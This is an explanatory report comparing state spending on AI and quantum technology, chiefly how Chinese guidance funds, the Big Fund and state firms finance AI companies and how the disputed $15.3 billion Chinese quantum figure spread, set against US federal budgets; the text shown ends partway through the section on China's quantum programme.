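# State investment in AI and quantum computing by China, Russia, Israel and Iran, and what it means for strategic competition

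## What states are buying, and how to read a spending figure

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which once required human thought, such as translating, writing computer programs or recognising a vehicle in a satellite photograph. A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of atoms, light or tiny circuits, and could be far faster than any ordinary computer on certain problems. Governments pay for research and equipment in both fields because they want the industries and the jobs. They also fear that a rival will get ahead, because both technologies have military uses and a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects bank transfers and military messages. American policy openly combines these motives. In a June 2026 executive order, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (Federal Register, 2026), President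 Donald Trump promised economic growth, well-paid jobs and stronger national security.

China, Russia, Israel and Iran are worth studying together because the same amount of money would buy something different in each. China works close to the technical frontier. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 30 notable AI models from Chinese organisations in 2025 and 50 from the United States. Russia is a large state at war, where laboratories compete with the army for money and engineers. Israel is small, but it is an American ally with American suppliers. Iran has to work around sanctions, so it may be unable to buy chips it has budgeted for. This report compares all four with the United States.

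### What governments pay for in AI

Much of the cost of modern AI is compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Training produces a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Statisticians often count compute in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI estimates that world capacity is 17.1 million H100-equivalents and has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a government with enough money for compute may still find no seller that is allowed to supply it.

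Some states build their own clusters of these chips. By 2025 China had 85 public or part-public AI supercomputers, Europe and Central Asia 44, North America 41, and the whole of the Middle East and North Africa 3, according to Stanford HAI, which draws on data from the research group Epoch AI. (A count like this treats a modest cluster and a giant one alike.)

States seldom build frontier models themselves. These are models at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at the time. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. Nearly half of the 95 were available through an interface that the developer controls and can close to a customer or a country. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and adapt it. A government may be able to use a capable model without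 having paid anything towards its training, so a small AI budget does not prove that a state has little AI capability.

Governments also fund research and researchers. In October 2026 the US Department of Energy announced $159 million for projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific discovery, along with $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). Some governments take stakes in companies. China does this through guidance funds, which are state investment funds that steer capital to chosen industries, and the US government has recently begun taking stakes in quantum firms. Governments also buy AI for their own use. According to Stanford HAI, the Department of Defense accounted for 73% of the $4.6 billion that US federal agencies put into AI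 contracts and similar agreements between 2013 and 2024. Such purchases can give a ministry a working tool while adding little to the country's own research.

### What governments pay for in quantum technology

"Quantum" in a budget covers computing, communication and sensing, which differ a good deal in purpose and in how close they are to use.

Quantum computers work with qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of both, and the states of several qubits can depend on one another in ways that ordinary bits cannot match. A quantum algorithm uses these properties to make the paths to wrong answers cancel out. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control all cause errors in physical qubits. To correct them, engineers spread one piece of information over many physical qubits and repeatedly run checks that reveal errors without disturbing the information. The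 group then acts as a single, more reliable qubit, called a logical qubit. Because every added qubit is also a new source of errors, this method helps only when the hardware's error rate is below a certain threshold. Larger groups then make fewer errors than smaller ones, which physicists call below-threshold error correction.

When a state announces a new quantum computer, the main thing to check is whether it is counting physical or logical qubits. *Quantum Computing* (2026), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives estimates of the number of physical qubits in one logical qubit that include 300, 1,000, 10,000 and higher. If the number is 1,000, a computer with 1,000 physical qubits has a single logical qubit. Many experimental machines have about 100 physical qubits or fewer. GAO expects that simulating important chemical reactions will take more than 100,000, and that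 breaking certain encryption methods may take more than a million.

Quantum communication means sending information in quantum states. In its best-known form, quantum key distribution, two parties exchange an encryption key in a way that makes eavesdropping detectable. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption that runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist attack by quantum ones. Quantum sensors use the sensitivity of quantum states to measure time, gravity or magnetic fields, which could help a submarine or an aircraft navigate without satellites. These sensors are closer to military use than quantum computers are. Trump's June order told the Department of War (the administration's name for the defence department) to pick sensor projects for deployment by 2028, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Ushering in the New Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026).

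A "quantum budget" can cover more than computing. GAO found that the United States has spent about $1 billion a year on quantum research since fiscal 2020, of which only about $200 million a year went to computing. Comparing the full $1 billion with another state's quantum computing budget would overstate US spending on computing about fivefold.

### Four questions to ask

Most of the errors in comparisons of national spending come from skipping one of these questions:

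1. Has the government announced the money, committed it or disbursed it?
2. Over how many years will it spend the sum?
3. Is all of it public money, or does the total include private money that officials expect to attract?
4. Is it for AI alone or quantum alone, or for a longer list of technologies?

Announced money is what a government says it will spend, committed money is what it has legally pledged, and disbursed money is what it has paid out. Announced money may never be committed or disbursed. On 21 May 2026, for example, the U.S. government announced letters of intent to give nine companies $2.013 billion in quantum awards under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises the semiconductor industry. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026), said the companies "will receive" the funds. But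 the letters were non-binding, as Quantum Computing Report's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes $2 Billion CHIPS Investment* pointed out, and IBM (2026), in line for the largest share, described its $1 billion as a "proposed" award.

On 8 September the department signed final awards with five of the nine companies. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, may receive up to $375 million, and Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum up to $100 million each. Hsiao's *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (2026) puts the total at $775 million, which is 38% of the headline figure from May. The GlobalFoundries award also covers work on chip packaging, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026). D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum handed over shares worth their full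 $100 million at signing, but about half of the cash due to them depends on meeting milestones, according to Ivezic's *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (2026). The May headline figure, the award maximums and the cash not tied to milestones are all correct, but only the last is much use for estimating what a laboratory can spend this year.

The period a figure covers matters just as much. Ten billion over five years is the same rate of spending as two billion a year, though the headline figure is five times as large. In an extreme case, the partners in Stargate, an American data-centre project, plan to invest "between $100 billion and $500 billion" by 2029, according to Stanford HAI. Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, so it does not belong in a table of American public spending, although its partners announced it at the White House and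 it is easy to mistake for a state programme. Officials also mix public and private money when they quote the target size of a public fund, because the target may include money from investors who have not yet signed anything.

AI has no agreed definition, so a government can also change its reported AI spending by changing what it counts as AI. The US National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives separate figures for programmes mainly about AI and for the AI-related part of programmes in fields such as robotics, cybersecurity and data analysis.

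| US fiscal year | AI programmes | AI-related part of other programmes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (final budget authority) | $2.24bn | $1.67bn | $3.91bn |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2.36bn | $1.83bn | $4.19bn |
| 2026 (President's request) | $1.83bn | $0.99bn | $2.82bn |

The 2026 request for AI was 22% below the 2025 figure on the narrow definition and about a third below it on the broad one. The council's summary presents the request as $2.8 billion, which is the broad figure, so comparing it with the narrow figure for 2025, $2.36 billion, would wrongly show an increase. Congress decides the final amount and need not follow the request. The council labels its 2024 figures "actual", but they are budget authority, meaning permission to spend, not payments.

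Adding up budget lines from different documents also risks double counting. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, warns in its quantum table that the amounts may overlap with those for other topics and programmes.

### Which exchange rate

China, Russia, Israel and Iran budget in yuan, roubles, shekels and rials, which analysts commonly convert to dollars in one of two ways. The market rate is the price at which banks trade the currencies. Purchasing power parity is a rate that statisticians calculate from what the same goods and services cost in each country. It usually makes spending in poorer countries look larger than the market rate does, because wages and rents there are lower.

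Suppose a government spends 10 billion units of its currency on AI. Ten units trade for a dollar, but goods that cost a dollar in the United States cost only five units at home. The programme is worth $1 billion at the market exchange rate and $2 billion at purchasing power parity. The right rate depends on what the government buys. Purchasing power parity suits engineers' salaries and other spending at local prices, while the market rate suits imported chips, which are bought at world prices. If 60% of the money goes on local staff and buildings and 40% on imported hardware, a fair estimate is $1.2 billion plus $0.4 billion, or $1.6 billion.

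Sanctions lower the estimate again, since a buyer who has to go through smugglers pays more than the list price. Iran has also run several exchange rates at once, so even "the market rate" needs explaining there. A multi-year pledge in a currency with high inflation loses value every year unless the government tops it up. The reliability of a dollar figure for any of these programmes therefore depends on the exchange rate and date used to calculate it.

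### The American yardstick

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is roughly 49 times the $5.9 billion or so that federal agencies awarded in AI contracts and grants in 2024. Stanford HAI sets the private figure beside a federal total of about $20.4 billion, which covers 2013 to 2024. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of 14 to 1, which understates the gap because it compares one year of private investment with twelve years of federal awards.

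Grants made up $15.9 billion of the $20.4 billion twelve-year total. The median grant was $304,000, and in 2024 roughly four-fifths of grant money came from the health department and the NSF, so the typical federal AI award pays for a modest research project. Stanford HAI calculated the total by adding up obligations, the sums that agencies had legally bound themselves to pay. Its figure for European governments, $3.7 billion over the same years, rests largely on the maximum values of contracts and leaves out grants, so the two totals are not comparable.

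Stanford HAI's figure of $5.9 billion for US federal spending on AI in 2024 is one of several defensible ones. The National Science and Technology Council's tables give $2.2 billion or $3.9 billion, depending on the definition. The figures differ partly because Stanford HAI counts purchases of AI as well as research. The council's tables also have no separate line for the National Security Agency or the intelligence agencies' research arm, although both take part in the programme. Even $5.9 billion is only about 2% of a year's private investment, so the federal budget is a poor guide to American strength in AI.

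That ratio can't be assumed to hold in other countries. Private AI investment in China came to $12.4 billion in 2025, less than a twentieth of the American figure. But according to the same Stanford survey, as reported by Quartz, this significantly understates China's total spending because it leaves out state money invested through guidance funds. Comparing private investment alone therefore overstates the relative spending of a country whose companies raise their capital privately.

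In quantum technology the federal government matters more, and its research spending has been roughly flat since 2022, which is a decline after inflation. Agencies spent $456 million in fiscal 2019, $1,041 million in 2022 and $1,036 million in 2023. Congress enacted $1,006 million for 2024, and the White House requested $998 million for 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Quantum Initiative Supplement to the President's FY 2025 Budget* (2024). The supplement's figures were still the latest government-wide ones when GAO reported in March 2026. The NSF requested $231 million for quantum research in fiscal 2026, almost exactly its 2024 level.

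The new money in 2026 goes to companies, on top of these research budgets. Besides the $775 million in CHIPS awards, the Department of Energy opened a contest in September with up to $215 million for American firms that reach set milestones towards a scientifically useful, error-corrected quantum computer (Graham, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*, 2026). The awards and the contest together nearly equal a year of federal spending on quantum research, but both figures are maximums, and neither is annual. More may follow, as lawmakers are pushing for higher defence spending on quantum technology, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Lawmakers Reportedly Pushing Higher Defense Spending on Quantum* (2026). Four of the companies on the Commerce Department's list have doubled their combined lobbying budget to $2.2 million a year.

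It is harder to establish what the money has produced, even for the US government. GAO's auditors found that the national quantum strategy has no performance measures for quantum computing and no estimate of future budgets. Officials told them that detailed national objectives were impractical because the technology is so young. That may be true, but the government still has no agreed way to judge what $200 million a year has achieved, even though it publishes its budget line by line.

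## How Chinese state money reaches AI companies

Chinese state money is harder to trace than American federal spending on AI because so much of it is invested in shares. Most of the American spending can be traced through contracts and grants. In China, a ministry puts capital into a fund, that fund invests in other funds, and one of those buys a stake in a company. The money that reaches an AI laboratory may not appear in any AI budget.

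The state's role has grown in recent years. Deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which is based partly on interviews with Chinese investors. Foreign investors pulled back as relations with the United States worsened. At home, new rules on wealth-management products and a 2021 crackdown on internet companies sharply reduced private investment. Chen's *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data firm Zerone tracks in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021.

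### From the finance ministry to a start-up

State money follows the priorities in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March 2026 and which runs to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in the previous one. The relevant chapters, translated into English in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, call for high-performance AI chips, national clusters of computing centres and an "AI+" programme to bring AI into science, factories, clinics and government offices. They contain no sums of money, and the plan matters to investors mainly for its vocabulary. Wang explains that official phrases such as "strategic emerging industries" serve as filters for new investments, and that provincial and city governments then rewrite the mandates of their own funds to match.

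The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, which the government launched on 26 December 2025, is the easiest chain to follow because officials have published its rules. 金 (2026), in *从基础研究重大专项到551亿创投基金，长三角如何接力科创*, and 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜京津冀基金与九只子基金达成合作意向，多地跨区域产业基金相继设立*, both in the Chinese financial press, describe four steps:

1. The finance ministry puts 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) from ultra-long special treasury bonds into a national fund company.
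2. The national company sets up three regional funds, for Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. Local governments, state-owned enterprises and financial institutions add money.
3. Each regional fund places at least 80% of its investments in sub-funds and buys stakes in companies directly with the rest. The plan is for more than 600 sub-funds, with an average size of no more than 1 billion yuan.
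4. The manager of each sub-fund, typically a private venture capital firm, chooses the companies. At least 70% of the sub-fund must go to companies at the seed or start-up stage.

The money reaches companies slowly. According to 金, by the end of October 2026 the 55.1 billion yuan Yangtze Delta fund had given preliminary approval to investments of 18.5 billion yuan and final approval to 5.6 billion. After ten months, its managers had therefore decided where to invest about a tenth of its money, and most of those decisions were for sub-funds, which still had to find companies to invest in.

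The China Development Bank and the finance ministry supplied most of the money for the state's main chip fund, known as the Big Fund. Other state banks invest as limited partners, who supply capital and normally let a manager choose the companies. Chinese officials call such outside money "social capital", which makes it sound private, but Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that it frequently comes from state-owned enterprises and state-run banks. So when officials say that 100 billion yuan of treasury money will mobilise a trillion, much of the trillion may come from other state sources.

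Banks also lend to companies directly. Outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology firms came to 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). A year later they came to 3.63 trillion yuan, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society in the DigiChina forum. These loans go to every kind of technology and borrowers must repay them, so they should not be counted as state investment in AI.

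### How large each vehicle is

| Vehicle | Date | Size | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase one | 2014 | 138.7bn yuan ($21.8bn) | Capital of the fund |
| Big Fund, phase two | 2019 | 204bn yuan ($29bn) | Capital of the fund |
| Big Fund, phase three | 2024 | 344bn yuan ($47.5bn) | Registered capital |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60bn yuan ($8.2bn) | Capital, nearly all from phase three of the Big Fund |
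| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund | December 2025 | 100bn yuan ($14bn) | Central government money |
| The same fund with all its partners | Over its lifetime | 1tn yuan ($140bn) | Target |
| All guidance funds | End of 2024 | 7.7tn yuan ($1.1tn) | Committed capital |

These rows overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. The AI fund's 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the Big Fund, its only outside investor, according to 新浪网's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally of investments by three national funds. The 7.7 trillion yuan presumably also covers the Big Fund.

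The Big Fund is a semiconductor programme. It backed SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, the memory manufacturer YMTC and several makers of chipmaking equipment. Its three phases total about 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. Wang compares that with the $52.7 billion that the US Congress appropriated for semiconductors in the CHIPS Act, but warns that the comparison is rough because the Big Fund buys shares and Chinese chip companies also receive subsidies and tax breaks.

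The industry and finance ministries set up the AI fund in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its export controls on chips. Cao reports in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that an official promised it would invest throughout the supply chain, from computing power to applications. The fund has never published a list of its investments. The Sina tally, based on company registrations and press reports, identified about 16 by October 2026, with disclosed payments of about 5.4 billion yuan, less than 10% of the fund after 21 months. The true figure may well be higher, because the fund led a round of more than $3.5 billion for the model developer Moonshot AI and its share of that round is not public. Several of the investments are also hard to reconcile with the aim of backing early-stage projects. Moonshot was on its sixth lettered funding round,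 and iFlytek, another of the 16, has been publicly traded for years.

Guidance funds as a whole have raised far less than their targets. By 2022 officials had set up 2,107 funds with a combined target of 12.84 trillion yuan, and the funds had raised 6.51 trillion, according to CSET's *In & Out of China*, which takes the second figure from the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO. Wang's total of 7.7 trillion yuan for the end of 2024 includes infrastructure partnerships. Without them, funds with a target of 10.39 trillion yuan had commitments of 6.44 trillion. Paid-in capital can be lower still. The China Internet Investment Fund, set up in 2017 with a planned size of 100 billion yuan, has 30.1 billion in paid-in capital, according to the Sina tally. If the national venture fund matches the average for guidance funds, it will raise roughly 500 or 600 billion yuan of its trillion-yuan target.

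### Why a twenty-year fund wants its money back in five

The national venture fund has a life of 20 years, ten for investing and ten for selling its stakes. Everyone who handles the money on its way to a company adds their own terms, and Wang finds that by the time it arrives, the investors often want a return within three to five years.

Local governments usually attach a reinvestment requirement (*fantou*), which obliges a company that takes the money to put some of it back into the local economy. A robotics start-up might build an assembly plant in the province that backed it when it would rather have hired researchers in Beijing. The officials who negotiate these terms change department or city every three to five years, and their promotion depends on the results they can show by then, so they have good reason to prefer a plant that opens in two years to a chip design that may work in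 nine.

Private managers have to sell a sub-fund's stakes before its fixed life ends, and that life is often much shorter than that of the national fund above it. One new regional fund in Hainan, for instance, has a maximum life of ten years. A company that receives money in the fourth year of such a fund has at most six years before the manager must sell its stake, and a careful manager won't wait until the last year.

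Investors protect themselves with redemption clauses, which oblige the company to buy back their stake, with interest, if it misses a revenue target, a valuation or a deadline for listing on the stock exchange. Suppose an investor puts in 100 million yuan at 8% interest, on condition that the company lists within five years. If the company fails to list, the investment becomes a loan, and the company owes about 147 million yuan when it has just failed to raise money from the public. According to Wang, more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Investors have begun to pursue founders' own assets, and founders who cannot pay end up on a national blacklist of debtors. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court also gives investors only six months to use the right once a company has missed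 its target. An investor who waits may lose the claim or find that another investor has already taken the company's cash.

There are exceptions. The China Internet Investment Fund led a 600 million yuan round for Unisound, a speech-recognition company, in 2018 and kept its stake until the company listed in Hong Kong seven years later, in June 2025. The fund first invested in the robot maker Unitree in 2022, and Unitree listed about four years later, in August 2026, which is closer to the usual investment period.

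Beijing knows about the problem, and on 21 October 2026 the central offices of the Communist Party and the government told state venture funds to adopt long-cycle assessment and better rules for selling their stakes, according to 第一财经's *中办、国办：政府出资的创业投资基金和国有资本创业投资基金强化投早、投小、投长期、投硬科技* (2026). Fujian province has gone further. Its new seed fund has a target of 1 billion yuan, a life of 15 years and a loss tolerance of 80%, according to 姚's *一周产业基金｜早期硬科技基金密集设立；容错机制探索提速* (2026). The province will judge the manager on the whole portfolio at the end and will not penalise them for any single failure. This should make managers more willing to take risks, but it does not address the rotation of officials or the redemption clauses that private co-investors write into their contracts.

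### Which AI companies the funds choose

The best evidence on where the money goes comes from Beraja and colleagues, four economists at MIT, Harvard and Oxford. They combined two commercial databases of Chinese investments with Tianyancha, which holds registration records for more than 80 million businesses. They needed the registration records because 73% of government funds' money went into other funds first. They followed the shareholdings through as many as four layers to firms that made a product or sold a service, and traced more than 90% of the money to companies. They identified AI companies by searching firms' descriptions of their own business for keywords such as "machine learning", "facial recognition", "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million firms matched, and government funds invested roughly $184 billion in 9,623 of them between 2000 and 2023.

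A company that automates factory conveyor belts could easily match one of those keywords, so $184 billion is a generous estimate of investment in AI as most readers understand it. Even if the funds spent all of it in the last ten years of the period, that would be about $18 billion a year, or about three times Stanford HAI's figure for US federal AI awards in 2024, which is based on a narrower definition. The Chinese funds also receive shares that they may sell at a profit, whereas US agencies don't get their grants back.

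Wang writes that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. This matches the Beraja study, which puts AI firms' share of government funds' investment at 23%. But the $184 billion that went to AI firms is only 20% of the $912 billion the study gives as the total for all government venture funds. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The study describes the $912 billion in one place as money invested and in another as the funds' total capital, and the figure is close to Zero2IPO's $940 billion for capital raised by 2022. If the 23% is a share of the money the researchers traced to companies, its denominator is about $800 billion, or 88% of $912 billion. That is close to the "more than 90%" they report tracing, so both percentages could be roughly right.

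It would be wrong to apply the 23% to today's 7.7 trillion yuan of commitments, because the result, almost $250 billion for AI, would count money that has been pledged but not yet received or invested. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study by Stanford's SCCEI, describes the 23% as going to 1.4 million AI-related firms. However, 1.4 million is the number of firms that matched a keyword, and fewer than one in a hundred of them received government venture money.

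Beraja and colleagues also compared the firms that government and private funds chose. They measured a firm's quality by how much software it had produced before any fund invested. Firms chosen by private funds had by then produced about three times as much as those chosen by government funds. Government funds were more evenly spread across the country. Poorer provinces had a larger share of government funds than of AI firms, and some of these provinces have almost no private venture capital.

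Software output at government-backed firms had grown by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than at privately backed firms. But growth rates tend to be high for firms that start from very little, and privately backed firms still had the higher total output. A count of software products is also a weak guide to their quality, and a poor measure for companies that make chips or robots. The paper concludes that the performance of government-backed firms is at odds with theories that stress corruption or waste, but adds that more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the investment.

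Government and private funds had both invested in 4,115 of the AI firms, and the government invested first in about 71% of those cases. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the firm directly than when its money had arrived through another fund, and the effect was strongest for firms with little software to show. Beraja and colleagues interpret this as a sign that local governments know which firms suit the coming policy, so their choices give investors information they could not have found themselves. Wang sees herding, with private investors treating whatever Beijing favours as a safe investment. The figures fit either account, because investors would rely most on an official's judgement when a firm has little to show, whether or not the official knew anything.

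### The two-trillion-yuan data-centre plan

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. Unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) said that the state planning agency and other government bodies were drafting a plan for a national network of computing hubs, and that state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them.

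The plan's two trillion yuan over five years averages 400 billion yuan (about $59 billion) a year. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Rhodium Group, an American research firm, expects 13 listed Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, 103% more than in 2025, and more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. One year of the plan therefore equals 43% of those companies' expected 2026 spending. The two figures may overlap, since China Mobile and China Telecom are themselves listed companies.

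A day after Bloomberg's report, the consultancy Trivium China objected that the figure was 18 months old. Its *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the figure to January 2025, when three government agencies issued guidelines on data infrastructure and officials told journalists that the programme would drive about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Bloomberg reported the same sum and period, so Trivium is very probably right about the source. Bloomberg added some detail, including a requirement that at least 80% of the chips be domestic.

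The 2 trillion yuan that officials cited in January 2025 was a forecast of total investment from all sources, not a committed budget. If the June plan rests on the same forecast, part of the five years has already passed, and some of the money is spending that companies would have done anyway.

Trivium calls the sum "peanuts" next to the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies are due to invest in 2026. One year of the plan is about 8% of that. Rhodium's figure for the 13 Chinese companies is a fairer comparison, at 18% of the American total. The gap has shrunk quickly. In 2025, American companies spent about ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones, according to an earlier Rhodium estimate cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. A dollar also buys more in China, where land and construction are cheaper. Moody's, the credit-rating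 agency, expects China to have 67 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2030 and the United States 100, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). The gap is much smaller in electricity than in dollars, though China's weaker chips do less computing per gigawatt.

### The state's share of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap open-weight models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, received state money when it was already successful. It raised two large rounds from outside investors within a year. The national AI fund holds 0.28% of the company, bought for about 0.98 billion yuan, according to the Sina tally. That price implies a valuation of around 350 billion yuan, so the fund probably invested before the second round (Series B), which valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

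DeepSeek has disclosed little about its Series B, but its investors appear in business registrations summarised in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). They hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. The largest contributors were private investors. Affiliates of the internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the partnership's capital. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, a broker that belongs to a state-owned group, each supplied around 7.7%, and China Telecom supplied a smaller share. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* also counts some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

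Earlier reports put the size of the round at about 105.5 billion yuan. If that figure is right, China Mobile alone invested about 8 billion yuan, eight times what the national AI fund had paid for its stake and more than all of that fund's traceable investments combined. The larger part of the state's contribution therefore came from the balance sheet of a state-owned telephone company, and a count of guidance funds alone would miss it.

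China Mobile and the Citic entity together own less than 3% of DeepSeek through this round. The state's true share is probably larger, because several of the other investors are venture capital funds that may have state-owned limited partners not named in DeepSeek's registration. State companies invested after the market had already picked DeepSeek as a winner, at a valuation of several hundred billion yuan, which reverses the usual order in the Beraja study. Their money can help pay for DeepSeek's computing. Stan quotes the company's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

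### Waste and results

Some state money has gone to data centres that weren't needed. China had proposals for more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, according to Wang. A national plan had called for such centres to go to western provinces, where electricity is cheap, but many were proposed for sites elsewhere. Many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether the power supply or the demand existed. The resulting small, scattered centres compete with the big cloud companies for scarce chips, so China can have idle data centres and a shortage of computing power at the same time.

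Large language models multiplied in the same way. By mid-2023 China had at least 130, about 40% of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, called this "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". The industry ministry then named humanoid robots a priority in November 2023, and more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years.

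The closure or deregistration of about 80,000 Chinese AI companies in the past two years is weaker evidence of a bubble than some commentators suggest. Beraja and colleagues found 1.4 million registered firms that matched their AI keywords. If the 80,000 come from a similar population, fewer than 6% of firms have disappeared in two years.

Chinese models have, however, become very cheap and widely used. Wang reports that competition among developers cut the price of using a model through its programming interface by more than 90%. Usage on China's public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the total for all of 2024. Chinese open-weight models have also overtaken American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with about 41% of downloads. *Two Loops* (2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic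 and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open models spread AI through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, and that their use there produces real-world data that American developers will find hard to match. Some products are already selling abroad. WeRide, a Guangzhou company, runs more than 100 driverless taxis in the Middle East.

Wang argues that the waste and the results have the same cause, and that the country gains an industry even though investors lose their money. The precedent is electric cars. Subsidies helped about 500 ventures start between 2015 and 2019. About 400 of them later closed, and the price war made the survivors' cars so cheap that BYD sold 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025.

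The comparison is weaker for AI because BYD gets paid for every car it exports, while a developer earns nothing from free downloads of its model. Rhodium puts the annual recurring revenue of all China's AI models at about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report combined. It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the state, since Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance funded much of the price war themselves and prices fell steeply outside China too. The idle data centres are easier to attribute to the government, because local officials promoted them to meet official targets. State money probably helped bring more companies into the market than private investors would have backed alone, and so made the price war fiercer, but no study has yet separated its effect from that of private spending.

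The government is divided on this. Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, the planning agency has tightened approvals for data centres, and the new Five-Year Plan calls for their "orderly development". But Wang found that many observers doubt officials will enforce any of this strictly, because low prices also spread AI through the economy, as the plan asks.

Stan reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now have negative cash flows, and that the STAR 50, an index of technology shares in Shanghai, fell by 43% between late July and late November 2026. Everyone in the funding chain usually relies on a stock-market listing to get their money back, and a missed listing can trigger a redemption clause. If the slump lasts, many AI companies could owe their investors repayment at about the same time.

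## China's quantum programme and the disputed $15 billion

Many of the state funds that invest in Chinese AI also invest in quantum technology, but the quantum industry is younger and depends more on public research money. Most of the country's important quantum results have come from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei and the national laboratory beside it. Foreign accounts of the programme nearly always quote a figure of $15.3 billion in public money. If China had spent that much, it would have outspent the US government by more than two to one.

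### How the figure spread

The $15.3 billion figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey. Its 2022 chart *Betting big on quantum* gave this as the public money that China "has committed" to quantum computing, compared with $7.2 billion for EU governments and $1.9 billion for the United States. McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor* (2026) repeats the figure for China, but on a map of "announced" investments in all quantum technologies. McKinsey cites "press search" as its source, labels the map "estimated and directional", and notes that the Chinese announcement dates from before 2023. According to PostQuantum's *The $15.3 Billion Number That Everyone Cites and Nobody Can Verify*, McKinsey has never explained how it calculated the figure.

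The map now shows about $6.0 billion for the United States, so China's apparent lead has shrunk from eight to one to about two and a half to one, although the Chinese figure has not changed. The earlier US figure of $1.9 billion was probably too low, since GAO's figure of about $1 billion a year from fiscal 2020 adds up to more than $2 billion by mid-2022.

Other writers describe the $15 billion in ways that McKinsey's label does not support. Kim and Monroe (2024), in *America is the undisputed world leader in quantum computing*, keep the eightfold ratio and describe the money as earmarked for computing alone. Tame (2023), in testimony to a congressional committee, cites a World Economic Forum estimate that China accounted for over half of $30 billion in planned public investment. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, writes that China itself "claims" more than $15 billion. ECIPE's *Benchmarking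 Quantum Technology Performance* uses the figure to rank China first, ahead of the EU at $10 billion and the United States at $5 billion. *Quantum Technologies* (2026), from the American policy group SCSP, calls it "estimated Chinese government spending". The OECD links "up to USD 15 billion" to a single laboratory, though it adds that nobody has reported the actual spending.

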